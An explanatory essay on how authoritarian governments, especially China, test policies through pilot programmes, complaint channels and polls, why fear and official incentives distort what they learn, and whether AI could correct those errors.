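# How Authoritarian Governments Test Policies and Gauge Public Reaction, and What AI Changes

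## Why rulers who punish criticism struggle to learn what people think

Authoritarian governments have leaders who can stay in office without winning a fair, contested election and who restrict the press and organised opposition. Like other governments, they adopt policies that fail or anger people, and they need a way to find out. Many try new policies in a few places first, run complaint hotlines, invite comments on draft laws, commission opinion polls and track what people write online. Some now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, mainly machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. China does all of this on a very large scale, and much of the research is about China.

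Regime learning is the process by which a government tries something, observes the results and the public reaction, interprets them and adjusts. Suppose a city government wants to charge households more for water. It tries the new price in one district and tracks meter readings, unpaid bills, calls to the complaint line and social media posts. Officials then have to interpret what they see. If complaints fell in the second month, people may have accepted the price, or they may have learned that complaining brings a visit from the police. The city then adjusts by abandoning the new price, changing it or extending it to other districts, and the adjusted policy becomes a new trial.

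Governments use this loop to learn both whether the policy works (do households use less water?) and whether people will tolerate it, which are easy to confuse. Fear does not affect a water meter's readings, so long as nobody tampers with the meter, but it does change what people choose to say and do where officials can see them, which is most of the evidence about tolerance.

### The dictator's dilemma

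In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) pointed out that dictators cannot know whether people worship them sincerely or only because they command it. One of his examples is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending Nero every prize, and when some of their envoys begged him to sing after dinner, he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

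The dictator's dilemma is that repression silences opponents but also deprives the ruler of honest information. Wintrobe concluded from it that dictators have more to fear the more powerful they become. The case of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu seems to support him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting the crowd's support. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and he was dead within four days.

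Whether the conclusion holds in general is another matter, and Gehlbach and his co-authors built a small mathematical model to check. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets cheers with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people cheer too. If *p* is the chance, before the rally, that the ruler is popular, then the chance after hearing cheers is

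*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 30% chance that a given person at a rally supports him, and that supporters always cheer. In a mild regime, where 10% of opponents would cheer anyway, seeing the person cheer raises his estimate to 81%. In a harsh regime, where 90% of opponents would cheer, it raises his estimate only to 32%, so he learns very little from the rally.

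The ruler must then decide whether to call out the security forces. In the model this always works, but it costs something, though less in a more repressive state, which already has the police on the payroll. When repression is light, the opposition believes the cheers and stays at home, so the ruler has no dilemma. When repression is very heavy, nobody believes the cheers, but calling out the police costs so little that the ruler always does it. When repression is between these extremes, a ruler who was unlikely enough to be popular in the first place bets that the cheers are real, while the opposition bets that they are not, and the opposition sometimes wins.

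In this model, the most repressive ruler knows the least and survives anyway. Ignorance therefore does not necessarily put a ruler in danger, and Wintrobe's conclusion does not follow from his premise. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the security forces obey and succeed, which Ceauşescu's army in the end did not.

In the model, a partly honest election also helps a ruler survive. If the opposition in the harsh regime above backs down once it is at least 60% sure that the ruler is popular, the ruler can rig the vote to win just under a third of the time when unpopular. A victory still convinces the opposition, because it knows the ruler could have lost. If the police do not intervene, the election raises the ruler's chance of survival from 32% to about 54%.

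### Preference falsification and a protest of ten

People who dislike a government can keep cheering it even when most of their neighbours dislike it too. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained this as preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately believes, usually from fear. In his account, people weigh the rewards of siding with the stronger camp, and the punishment they avoid by doing so, against the discomfort of lying about their beliefs. As the opposition appears to grow, siding with it gets safer, and the people who most hate lying switch first.

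Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise everyone at the time. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring, Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric leading the movement against the Shah, privately told associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled one another as well as their rulers. Because he chose revolutions that nobody had foreseen, his cases show how public calm can hide a weak regime, but not how often it does.

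In a simple example, ten citizens dislike a new policy. Each will join a street protest once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold.

| Citizen | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold after | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first, A protests alone. B and C would each join if two people were already protesting, but there is only one, so they stay at home, and so does everyone after them. The ruler counts one protester. Then B becomes slightly angrier and is now willing to join a single other person, but tells nobody. The next time A protests, B joins. Two protesters are enough for C to join, then D follows, and so on to J, so the ruler counts ten.

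Nine of the ten citizens feel as they did before. The average threshold has fallen from 4.6 to 4.5, so even a perfect secret poll measuring the average would have shown almost no change.

The example is a smaller version of one with a hundred people that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule that a protest can reach everyone only if, for every number *L* smaller than the full group, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or lower. Before B's change, this condition is not met when *L* is one, because only A has a threshold that low. By the same rule, if all ten citizens had a threshold of one, nobody would protest because nobody would go first, even though they would be far angrier on average than the ten in the table.

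A ruler should take this somewhat less seriously than the table suggests. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people occasionally join too early or hold back too long. A little of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to a single gap in the sequence, because someone eventually joins despite the gap. It also let protests start in groups where nobody was willing to go first. Both effects were stronger in larger groups and made the outcome depend more on how much people cared. If real crowds behave this way, the general level of anger is still worth measuring.

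Rulers have to measure private anger quietly. In Kuran's model, a rise in that anger can make a revolution possible without starting one, but news that many others are secretly unhappy can set it off. The event that triggers a revolution may be of a kind that has failed to do so before. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor whose death began the Arab Spring. His case was caught on film and spread widely. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and commission opinion polls that only officials may read because they want to know what the public thinks without the public finding out.

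### How information travels in China

In China, the ruler has difficulty with officials as well as with citizens. Mainland China has five levels of government: the centre in Beijing, the provinces, the prefectures (mostly cities and the surrounding countryside), the counties and the townships. Each level has a Communist Party committee alongside the government, and the committee's secretary outranks the governor or mayor. Party bodies generally choose the leading officials one level down.

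Chinese citizens vote directly for delegates to township and county congresses, but the Party controls who can realistically stand, and no voter can remove a mayor, a governor or the national leadership. China therefore lacks the semi-competitive election that helps the ruler in the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors. It also has no free press. The Party supervises newspapers and broadcasters and holds internet companies responsible for what their users post.

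A report from a township may therefore pass through three more levels before it reaches Beijing, and at each step the person writing it hopes to be promoted by the person reading it. For a long time, economic growth was one of the main things superiors rewarded. According to *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), local officials responded by manipulating the statistics, or by chasing short-term growth and leaving debt and pollution to their successors. Fear and ambition can thus distort even the evidence of whether a policy works. That evidence looked safe in the water example because it came from meters, but a frightened official may misreport the readings.

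Rulers also need to know what powerful colleagues are planning, and a complaint hotline won't warn them of a coup. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of research on the subject, Talgatova (2026) treats this as a separate need, since threats from the elite and threats from the public require information about different people.

### Would AI cure the problem or make it worse?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) made the best-known case that AI will help dictators. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process so much information fast enough, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American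 one. He argues that AI removes this limit. Concentrating information, once a handicap for dictatorships, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century", because machine learning improves with more data and a government that ignores privacy can put a billion people's records into a single database.

His main illustration is medical research, where a state could order everyone to hand over their DNA. The example supports his case but is a poor guide to public opinion, because frightened people can hide their opinions but can't change their DNA. For opinions, he has to imagine a future North Korea in which people wear bracelets that detect anger when they look at a picture of the leader. The bracelets would avoid preference falsification by measuring the body instead of relying on what people say. If something like this worked reliably, much of the dictator's dilemma would disappear.

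Farrell, Newman and Wallace wrote their article in reply to this kind of argument. A machine-learning system makes a guess, receives a score and adjusts, and it improves only if the score reflects reality. They doubt that an authoritarian state can supply such a score. Officials falsify the data, the leader's beliefs influence what the software is designed to do and how people read its results, and few people can safely point out errors. Suppose the police train software to find likely dissidents from past arrest records. It will flag members of the groups the police already suspected, the police will arrest more of them, and the new arrests will appear to confirm the software's predictions. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but there the people affected can protest or seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the leaders may not notice the error and may come to trust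 results that largely reflect their own assumptions.

Neither article tested its argument much. Farrell later called his article's claims "plausibility claims" and credited Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, with the first serious test of a similar argument, which used Chinese social media posts. Both articles came out before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when governments could not yet easily use software to read every complaint in full or simulate a citizen.

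Harari disagrees with Farrell and his co-authors mostly about where data come from. Harari writes as though the information already exists and the state needs only to collect and process it. Farrell and his co-authors think people produce information in response to whoever is collecting it, and shade it or hold it back when they have reason to. Harari's account better describes a state that counts cars with roadside cameras, while the other better describes one that asks drivers whether they like the new toll, or asks a county chief how many potholes remain. More computing power helps a great deal with counting cars. It helps officials learn what drivers think only if the software can recover what the drivers left out, or if officials find a source that fear has not distorted.

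More recent writing tends to reject both extremes. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has found public dissent still rising in China as digital control has deepened. They take this as a sign that the technology has not delivered total control, but allow that surveillance may have prevented some protests. Nobody can observe how many there would have been without it. The figures also bear mainly on how well the government controls protest, which can differ from how well it understands public opinion.

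### Two routes to a longer-lasting regime

Regime durability means how long a regime survives, and researchers often express it as a yearly probability of falling. Small differences in that probability add up over time. A regime with a 4% chance of falling each year has about a 44% chance of lasting twenty years, compared with about 67% for a regime with a 2% chance.

AI could lower that yearly risk by helping the government learn what people think or by helping it repress them. In the example of the ten citizens, just after B has become angrier, a government that learns well might discover what upset B and fix the policy, so that B again waits for two companions and A protests alone. If the government is better at repression, it might arrest A instead. Nobody would then protest, although all ten would still dislike the policy, and the ruler would have even less idea how many opponents the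 policy has.

An observer who only counts protesters could not tell which had happened, because the streets would be calm either way. Both routes can also use the same software. A program that sorts complaints by subject can help a ministry find which policy to fix, and it can help the police find where B lives. Evidence that AI makes policing more effective therefore doesn't show that it helps rulers understand the public, and neither finding by itself shows that a regime will last longer. Talgatova lists the long-term effect of information control on regime stability among the field's unsettled questions.

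*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* describes repression as having two opposed effects on a ruler's survival. It helps directly by heading off unrest, but hurts indirectly by hiding discontent. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what the dictator stands to lose later. A dictator with more to lose picks subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes a wrong policy choice more likely. Such a ruler might receive an accurate report of public anger but have no subordinate able to work out how to respond.

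## Pilot programmes: how the centre tests a policy and what it misreads

A pilot programme (*shidian* in Chinese, literally "experimental point") is a policy that selected localities try before the central government decides whether to adopt it nationally. It mainly tests whether the policy works, so fear should distort the results little, as with the water meters. The centre still misreads its pilots, because officials tend to run them in rich places and work unusually hard on them, and Beijing seems to allow for this only partly.

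The economists Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mention experimental points or zones. They sorted these into 633 pilots started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The figures below come from that working paper. The *Journal of Political Economy* later published a revised version, Wang and Yang (2025), whose abstract draws the same main conclusions.

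### From guidelines to national policy, or to silence

A pilot starts when a ministry publishes general guidelines. If the policy involves several ministries, the others may sign the guidelines too, and so may the State Council, China's cabinet. Usually the centre then picks provinces to run the trial, and each provincial government picks cities or counties within the province. In about 40% of pilots, localities could volunteer for at least some of the places, and in the rest the centre assigned them.

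Each site then publishes an action plan with the local details. If the ministry wants to see more, it adds another wave of sites. On average, a pilot had more than two waves, involved about 19 sites and lasted two and a quarter years.

When the centre is satisfied with a pilot, it names some of the sites "demonstration zones", advertises their experience to the rest of the country and issues a document that makes the policy national. The Chinese phrase for this is "from point to surface". When the centre is dissatisfied, the pilot stops spreading. Ministries rarely cancel a failed pilot explicitly, so there is often no official account of what went wrong. Possible reasons include high costs, an ineffective policy and unexpected public opposition. A pilot can therefore also show what people will put up with, though officials don't design it for that purpose.

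Carbon trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide, became national policy in 2021 after a single wave of pilots. That wave began in 2011 in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chongqing and in the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei, all among the more developed parts of the country.

China's county fiscal empowerment reform let provinces bypass the prefectures and deal with counties directly, which gave the counties more control over their money. The pilot ran for more than a decade and covered 1,246 counties in more than ten waves, starting in richer regions and moving to poorer inland ones. It ended in 2015, and the centre never extended the reform to the whole country.

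About 54% of finished pilots became national policy, or about 45% counting pilots that were still running when the data end. Approval was therefore far from automatic, even though the centre had thought each policy promising enough to try. For some pilots, though, the centre had partly made the decision in advance. It had set a timetable for national rollout before the trial began in 31% of all pilots, and 62% of those went national, compared with 36% of the others.

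### Land reform and "experimentation under hierarchy"

The Chinese Communist Party began piloting policies in the 1940s, when it redistributed land in the areas it controlled during the revolution. It lacked the capacity to carry out such a complicated policy everywhere at once, so it went region by region and changed the policy along the way. In the 1980s and 1990s Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, two of the most senior leaders of the reform period, made the practice a principle. The earlier trials had mostly spread a model that the centre had already chosen, but the later ones were more open-ended, and localities could come up with solutions that nobody in Beijing had thought of.

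The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the standard account in two articles in 2008. He called the Chinese method "experimentation under hierarchy" to distinguish it from federal systems, where a state can pass a law on its own authority and other states copy it if they like the result. In Heilmann's account, localities supply much of the initiative, but the method works only because a strong centre protects them while they experiment, picks out the lessons that apply elsewhere and keeps the regions from diverging.

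Other researchers think this gives Beijing too much credit. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, argue that many of the important reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials who acted without the centre's approval or in defiance of an explicit ban. On this view, the centre often contributed mainly by dropping its objections.

Wang and Yang's data can't settle the argument, because their database includes a trial only once the centre has endorsed it. Local experiments that Beijing ignored or shut down early are missing. The 54% adoption rate therefore covers only ideas the centre already liked, and it would presumably be lower if it included everything local officials had tried.

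### Which places get the pilots

The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning body that oversees many pilots, has said that sites "should be fairly representative". If a policy works better in rich counties than in poor ones, a trial held in rich counties will overstate how well it works in the country as a whole.

To check whether ministries follow this advice, Wang and Yang compared the places in each pilot with the places left out, using economic output per person in the year before the pilot began. They compared cities and counties only with others in the same province. For each pilot they calculated a *t*-statistic, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the amount of random variation one would expect in that gap:

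*t* = (average of chosen places − average of other places) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀)

Here *n* is the number of places in each group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much places within the group differ. Suppose a province has 30 counties and puts 10 of them in a pilot. Output per person averages 62,000 yuan in the chosen ten and 50,000 yuan in the other twenty, with a standard deviation of 15,000 in both groups. The expected random variation is then about 5,800 yuan, and *t* is 12,000 / 5,800, or about 2.1. If the province had chosen the ten counties at random, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than one time in ten.

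About a quarter of pilots had only one site, too few for the test, so Wang and Yang pooled each of these with four other single-site pilots chosen at random.

Ministries often practise positive site selection, which means choosing test localities that are richer or better run than the average place where the policy would later apply. The chosen places were richer in 80.7% of pilots, compared with the roughly half expected if ministries chose sites by lottery. A test of representativeness flagged about half of pilots as unrepresentative, compared with the 10% or so expected under a lottery. The pattern also appears when places are compared by population or government revenue instead of output per person. It has weakened modestly since 1980, which may mean that the centre has learned something about running pilots.

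The bias towards rich pilot sites does not seem to be explained by either of two good reasons for starting there. One is that a well-run city may carry out a difficult policy properly, so that any failure can be blamed on the policy itself. That would predict a larger bias in complicated pilots involving several ministries, but it was about the same as in simple ones. The other is that the centre may have already decided on the policy and be using the pilot as a rehearsal, which makes representative sites less important. That would predict a larger bias in pilots with a rollout timetable, but the bias was larger in those without one (an average *t* of 2.95, against 2.12), so the sites were less representative when the centre had more to learn from the pilot.

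Wang and Yang also simulated which sites a sensible planner would choose if the planner wanted not only to learn but also to get good results during the trial or persuade doubters. Even a planner who cared only about the expected results would rarely choose sites as rich as the real ones. Fewer than 5% of the best designs had a *t* above 1, while the average *t* in real pilots was about 2.6.

### Careers, patrons and protests

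Much of the explanation is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty a superior has in getting honest reports and effort from subordinates whose interests differ. The planning commission wants a fair test, but a mayor wants a promotion, and taking part in a successful pilot is associated with a 22.3% higher chance of getting one. Taking part in a failed pilot brings no comparable gain.

To see whether ambition affects who takes part, Wang and Yang estimated each prefecture leader's chance of promotion from age, rank and time in office. A younger leader with higher posts still open has more to gain from a showpiece than one close to retirement. The same prefecture joined more pilots in years when its leader had more to gain. Pilots that accepted volunteers also had richer sites than pilots where the centre assigned the places.

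Ministers also favour provinces where they have worked. When a new minister had once worked full-time in a province, the number of pilots the ministry gave it rose by 28.8%. Almost all of the increase came from pilots whose sites the ministry assigned itself, as one would expect if the minister were choosing them.

Wang and Yang estimate that these political motives account for nearly half of the bias towards rich places. That estimate is probably rough, because with all the control variables included, the effects of leaders' ambition and ministers' ties are each significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard.

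The centre's own preference for avoiding unrest matters more for learning about public opinion. Prefectures with recent social or political unrest were less likely to become pilot sites, particularly when the centre assigned them. The effect of a single protest is tiny (about 0.003 fewer pilots the next year, against a sample average of about two), so this matters mostly for places with many protests. Wang and Yang attribute the pattern to the centre's concern for stability, and a government would understandably avoid testing a pension cut in a city that had riots the year before.

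A pilot that avoids cities with a history of protest under-represents the places most likely to object. Suppose that a third of cities would protest against a new fee, and that most of them have protested before. A pilot that leaves out cities with such a history may well meet little opposition, and the centre may conclude that the public accepts the fee. The centre can make this mistake even if nobody falsifies the results and nobody in the pilot cities hides an opinion.

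### Extra money during the trial

Once a pilot begins, the local government has a reason to make it work. Wang and Yang matched each pilot to a category of county spending, such as agriculture or education and health, and found that spending in that category rose by about 5% compared with the same county's other categories and with the same category elsewhere. The increase was larger where the leader had stronger prospects of promotion.

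When the policy later went national, the counties new to it did not raise their spending in the same way, whether or not their leaders were ambitious. The pilot had therefore tested the policy together with extra money that the rest of the country did not get.

Officials with strong prospects also wrote implementation plans that differed more from those of earlier participants. Wang and Yang take this as a sign of effort, since a leader who wants Beijing's attention has little to gain from copying a colleague. They can't say whether the variety produced better versions of the policy or led officials to avoid a version that was already known to work.

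Pilot results can mislead even when officials don't invent their figures. A county that spends more on a school reform may get better schools and truthfully report the improvement. The report is misleading only if the reader assumes that other counties will see the same improvement.

### How far Beijing is fooled

This would matter little if the centre knew about it and discounted the results. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for lucky events that could improve a pilot's results without improving the policy itself. If the centre interprets pilot results correctly, such luck should not affect whether it adopts the policy.

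One kind of luck came from land. Chinese counties earn money when they convert farmland to other uses. How much they earn depends partly on terrain, since steep land is hard to build on, and partly on national interest rates, which affect demand for property. Together these produce windfalls that have nothing to do with the pilot. According to the working paper, if a pilot county's land revenue doubled for such reasons, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. (The underlying estimate is for the logarithm of revenue. If that is the natural logarithm, an exact doubling works out at about 2.0 points.)

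The other kind came from changes of leader after a pilot had started. Sometimes a prefecture's new Party secretary had more to gain from its success than the predecessor did. A one-standard-deviation rise in career incentives made the policy 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the pilot began had no such effect.

The land effect is small relative to the share of policies in that sample that went national, which was about half. The leadership effect is larger relative to its sample's average of about a third. Wang and Yang conclude that the centre partly mistakes good luck for good policy. Another possibility is that a county with money to spare or an ambitious new secretary also lobbies harder for adoption. Beijing might then be giving way to pressure rather than misjudging the evidence, though the country would end up with the same policies.

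The county fiscal reform shows how the choice of pilot sites can distort results. In the first two years, the pilot counties were far richer than the others (*t* of about 9). By 2007 the bias had reversed, toward poorer counties (*t* of about −6). Wang and Yang estimate that the reform helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and that these effects would have cancelled out in a national rollout, with no net effect on growth. If the centre had decided after two years, it would have seen mostly counties that benefited. Instead it kept adding waves, which reached the poorer counties, and eventually dropped the reform. This is how a pilot is supposed to work, though Wang and Yang do not show that the centre dropped the reform because of the poor results.

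When the centre adopts a policy, places that resemble the pilot sites benefit most. Among non-participating counties, those one standard deviation less similar to the sites grew about 0.6 percentage points more slowly after rollout, when average growth was about 8%. Because the sites are mostly rich, national policies may favour rich regions. Wang and Yang report a similar pattern for counties whose leaders' career incentives resemble those of leaders at the pilot sites, but it disappears when they compare counties under the same policy.

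### What happens to a pilot's results after rollout

Wang and Yang also compared policies' effects on economic growth in the pilot sites with their effects elsewhere after national adoption. The effects elsewhere were 74% smaller on average.

Suppose a pilot raises growth in output per person by one percentage point. In a county where output is 50,000 yuan per person, that is an extra 500 yuan per person in the first year. If the effect shrinks by the average amount after rollout, a similar county that gets the policy then gains only 130 yuan. If the policy costs 200 yuan per person to run, the pilot county has a net gain of 300 yuan per person, while the later county loses 70. A government that expected the pilot's result to hold everywhere would adopt a policy that leaves most of the country worse off.

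Some of this shrinkage would occur even if every pilot had representative sites and ordinary funding. The centre tends to adopt policies whose pilots went well, and some of those succeeded by chance. Those policies will usually look worse the next time, just as a student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next. The 74% is also an average across many policies and covers only economic growth, so it is a poor guide to how a policy on air pollution or hospital care will perform.

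In the working paper, the figure rises to 85% after accounting for site selection and leaders' incentives. By the paper's own definition, this should mean that 85% of the effect disappears, which would leave 75 of the 500 yuan. This is strange because richer sites and extra effort are supposed to cause the shrinkage, so accounting for them should leave less of it unexplained. The paper says only that the centre could use such information to improve its corrections. The 74% figure is easier to interpret and the better one to use.

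Biased trials also occur in democracies, though a large bias is not inevitable. Wang and Yang cite research on home energy-saving programmes in the United States, where the early sites were unusually favourable, and on government "nudge units", which test small changes to things like official letters and found smaller effects at scale. They also cite studies that found little bias of this kind among American states that adopted new policies early, and in trials of cash transfers and small loans in poor countries.

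### Whether pilots helped, and what changed after 2013

Wang and Yang note that they do not compare piloting with adopting national policies untested, so this evidence does not show that governments should stop piloting. A biased test may still be much better than none. If the centre had imposed the county fiscal reform everywhere in 2003, every poor county would have been exposed to it, and no untouched counties would have been left for comparison.

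Many economists give pilots a good deal of credit for China's growth since the 1980s. Trials let the government avoid making some mistakes nationwide, and they let reformers start when opposition was too strong for a national law. Pilots can also prepare the public for a policy. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) argues that earlier research had neglected the public's part in pilots, especially for controversial social policies. If a pilot is meant to win people over, it makes sense to choose an attractive site, but the centre then has to allow for that choice when it judges the results.

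Ministries started fewer than ten pilots a year on average in the 1980s and 1990s and a record 76 in 2013, but the yearly number had nearly halved by 2020. The decline is partly due to an administrative change. Several ministries took direct control of their local branches' staff and budgets from local governments, and ran fewer pilots afterwards.

The decline also coincides with a change in how China is governed. Xi Jinping became Party leader in late 2012 and has favoured what officials call "top-level design", in which the centre plans reforms as a whole and localities carry them out. Beijing had a real grievance that localities ignored its orders, which were said never to leave Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound. Scholars disagree about how harmful this change has been. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) describes one view that local experiments are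 vital to the regime's resilience, and that a leadership concerned with its own survival would therefore have little reason to discourage them.

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traces 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 82% of the policies started with local governments. But the share of an average prefecture's policies that involved the centre rose from about 30% before 2013 to 42% by 2020, and local documents came to resemble the central ones about twice as closely.

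Promotion patterns changed at the same time. Before 2013, a prefecture leader who was one standard deviation more innovative (launching or quickly taking up local ideas that later spread) was 8.2% more likely to be promoted. After 2013 that advantage disappeared. Adopting central policies quickly had previously made no difference, but leaders who did so were now 7.8% more likely to be promoted. Officials therefore had more reason to adopt central policies quickly than to try local ideas.

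In a summary of the research, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate that central industrial policies fit local conditions 18–22% less well than local ones. They cite provinces with little wind that built wind farms on central orders. They put the lost output at 400 billion yuan and say that the costs of centralisation are more than four times its benefits. The calculation is rough and covers only industrial policy, where success is easiest to measure.

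Centralisation can help good policies spread faster. Local leaders who compete for the same promotions avoid copying each other's ideas, because copying a policy gives credit to the rival who invented it. Beijing, for instance, rejected Shanghai's well-regarded auctions of car licence plates and chose a lottery. Once the centre has taken up a policy, local leaders can adopt it without helping a rival.

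Top-level design has not ended piloting. Ministries still started roughly 40 pilots in 2020, several times the yearly average of the 1980s and 1990s. The larger loss may be of local ideas, since officials who no longer gain from inventing policies will bring the centre fewer to test.

### Which of these errors AI could correct

The easiest error to correct is having too many rich sites in the pilot. Suppose a policy adds 3 points to growth in rich counties and subtracts 1 point in poor ones. If 80% of the pilot counties are rich, the average effect in the pilot is +2.2 points. If only 30% of the country's counties are rich, a national rollout would average +0.2 points. An analyst who knows both shares can reweight the results in a minute without AI.

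Machine learning would help when a policy's effect depends on dozens of characteristics at once, and language models would help with reading the documents. Luo and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, along with human assistants, to check which phrases in local government reports named an actual policy. A ministry could use similar software to read every site's action plan and spending records, identify the sites that had received unusual help and discount their results. Wang and Yang found the extra spending with ordinary statistics, so this is quite feasible.

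But reweighting works only if the pilot includes some poor counties. If it has none, the software can only extrapolate from rich ones, and a more powerful model may make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. The same problem arises if the pilot leaves out places with a history of unrest. Simulated citizens might fill some of the gap, but someone would still have to check their responses against those of real people in those places.

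Localities also often run several pilots at once. Shen, a Stanford University researcher who compared climate policy in Hangzhou and Xiamen, notes that these pilots interact, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If a city starts a carbon pilot and a transport pilot in the same month and its emissions fall, analysts cannot work out how much each pilot contributed from that city's data alone, however much computing power they have. Starting the pilots at different times in different cities would help much more than extra computing power.

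Software could also choose better sites by sorting counties into groups with similar incomes, industries and records of protest, then drawing some at random from each group. Statisticians knew how to do this long before modern AI, and the planning commission already asks for representative sites. But no one is willing to overrule ministers who favour provinces where they used to work or governors who volunteer showpiece cities. AI might help a little by making the favouritism easier to see. A central office could run Wang and Yang's test on each proposed list of sites and send back the worst lists before the pilot began.

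Faster measurement looks more useful. If sensors, payment records and administrative data showed a policy's effects within weeks, the centre could see after national rollout that the new counties were getting a quarter of the promised benefit, and change course. At present it decides while the extra money is still flowing. But local leaders would also learn sooner which indicators Beijing was watching, and could focus on those.

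Better analysis doesn't remove that problem, because it comes from incentives. If the software starts to discount extra spending, an ambitious mayor can instead assign the best staff to the pilot, which won't appear in the budget. If the centre stops rewarding successful pilots, mayors will have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to volunteer or try hard. Wang and Yang suggest that letting ambitious officials run pilots may be one of the ways the centre gets them to make an effort. A government could reward officials for running informative trials, including those that show a policy to be useless, but that would require superiors who welcome bad news.

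China is now piloting AI as a tool of city government. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2026) and eight other central bodies released guidelines on "AI plus urban governance", which call for sensors on city infrastructure, data sharing between departments, and AI agents that help run services. Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) adds that the ministry plans a network to monitor cities' "vital signs". If these systems work, they could provide the fast measurement that earlier pilots lacked.

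The guidelines mention the pilot cities in only one sentence, in a paragraph about funding, and give no rule for choosing them. Elsewhere they encourage the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong to go first in developing joint forms of governance. These are among the richest parts of China, and if the pilot cities come mainly from there, they will be unrepresentative in the usual way. The guidelines also instruct localities to count successful uses of AI in "relevant evaluation systems", but don't specify whose performance those systems evaluate. The ministries that launched the programme will also judge it, since they promise to assess the results and sum up experience that other places can copy.

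## Complaint lines and public consultation

If the central government avoids piloting a policy in cities prone to unrest, it learns little about how the people most likely to object would react. Complaint channels can provide some of this information because anyone can use them, including people in cities not chosen for a pilot. China bans opposition parties and arrests people who organise protests, but it also runs petition offices, online mailboxes and telephone hotlines across the country, and publishes many draft laws for comment.

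### Why a government that bans opposition invites complaints

Leaders can use complaints to learn about local failures that the responsible officials would rather hide, such as an unpaid pension or a road that was recorded as built but never was. People also complain one at a time. In the earlier example of ten citizens, if B had called a hotline instead of joining A's protest, officials would have learned of B's anger, but C and D would not have known about it and would have stayed home.

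The political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev, in *Retrofitting Leninism* (2021), calls this arrangement controlled inclusion. A Leninist party claims to govern by gathering the views of the masses, but it can't allow the masses to organise themselves. Gueorguiev argues that modern communications have eased this tension by letting the Party collect views from millions of people separately and use them to check on local officials and plan policy.

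Complaint lines only work if people bother to complain. According to *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017), a person complains if the value of getting the problem solved, multiplied by the chance that complaining will solve it, exceeds the cost of complaining. Suppose a mended streetlight is worth 50 yuan to a resident and writing a letter takes time worth 15 yuan. If she thinks there is a 43% chance of success, she expects to gain 21.5 yuan and writes. If officials ignore a few letters and her estimate falls to 20%, she expects only 10 yuan and gives up. The light is still broken, but officials no longer hear about it and may mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement.

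Fear also deters complaints. The resident can complain about a streetlight without much worry, but if she accuses the county Party secretary of taking bribes, she may face consequences far worse than losing 15 yuan. Complaints are therefore a less reliable guide to corruption than to broken streetlights, and they are even less reliable as a guide to what people think of the national leadership.

### Petition offices, mailboxes and hotlines

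The oldest of these channels is petitioning (*xinfang*, "letters and visits"). Party and government bodies run offices that take complaints by letter or in person. Petitioners who fail to get a complaint resolved in the county can take it to the prefecture, then the province and finally Beijing. But petitioners who travel to the same office may meet one another, and they can protest outside it. Distelhorst and Hou point out that online channels avoid this by keeping people away from government buildings.

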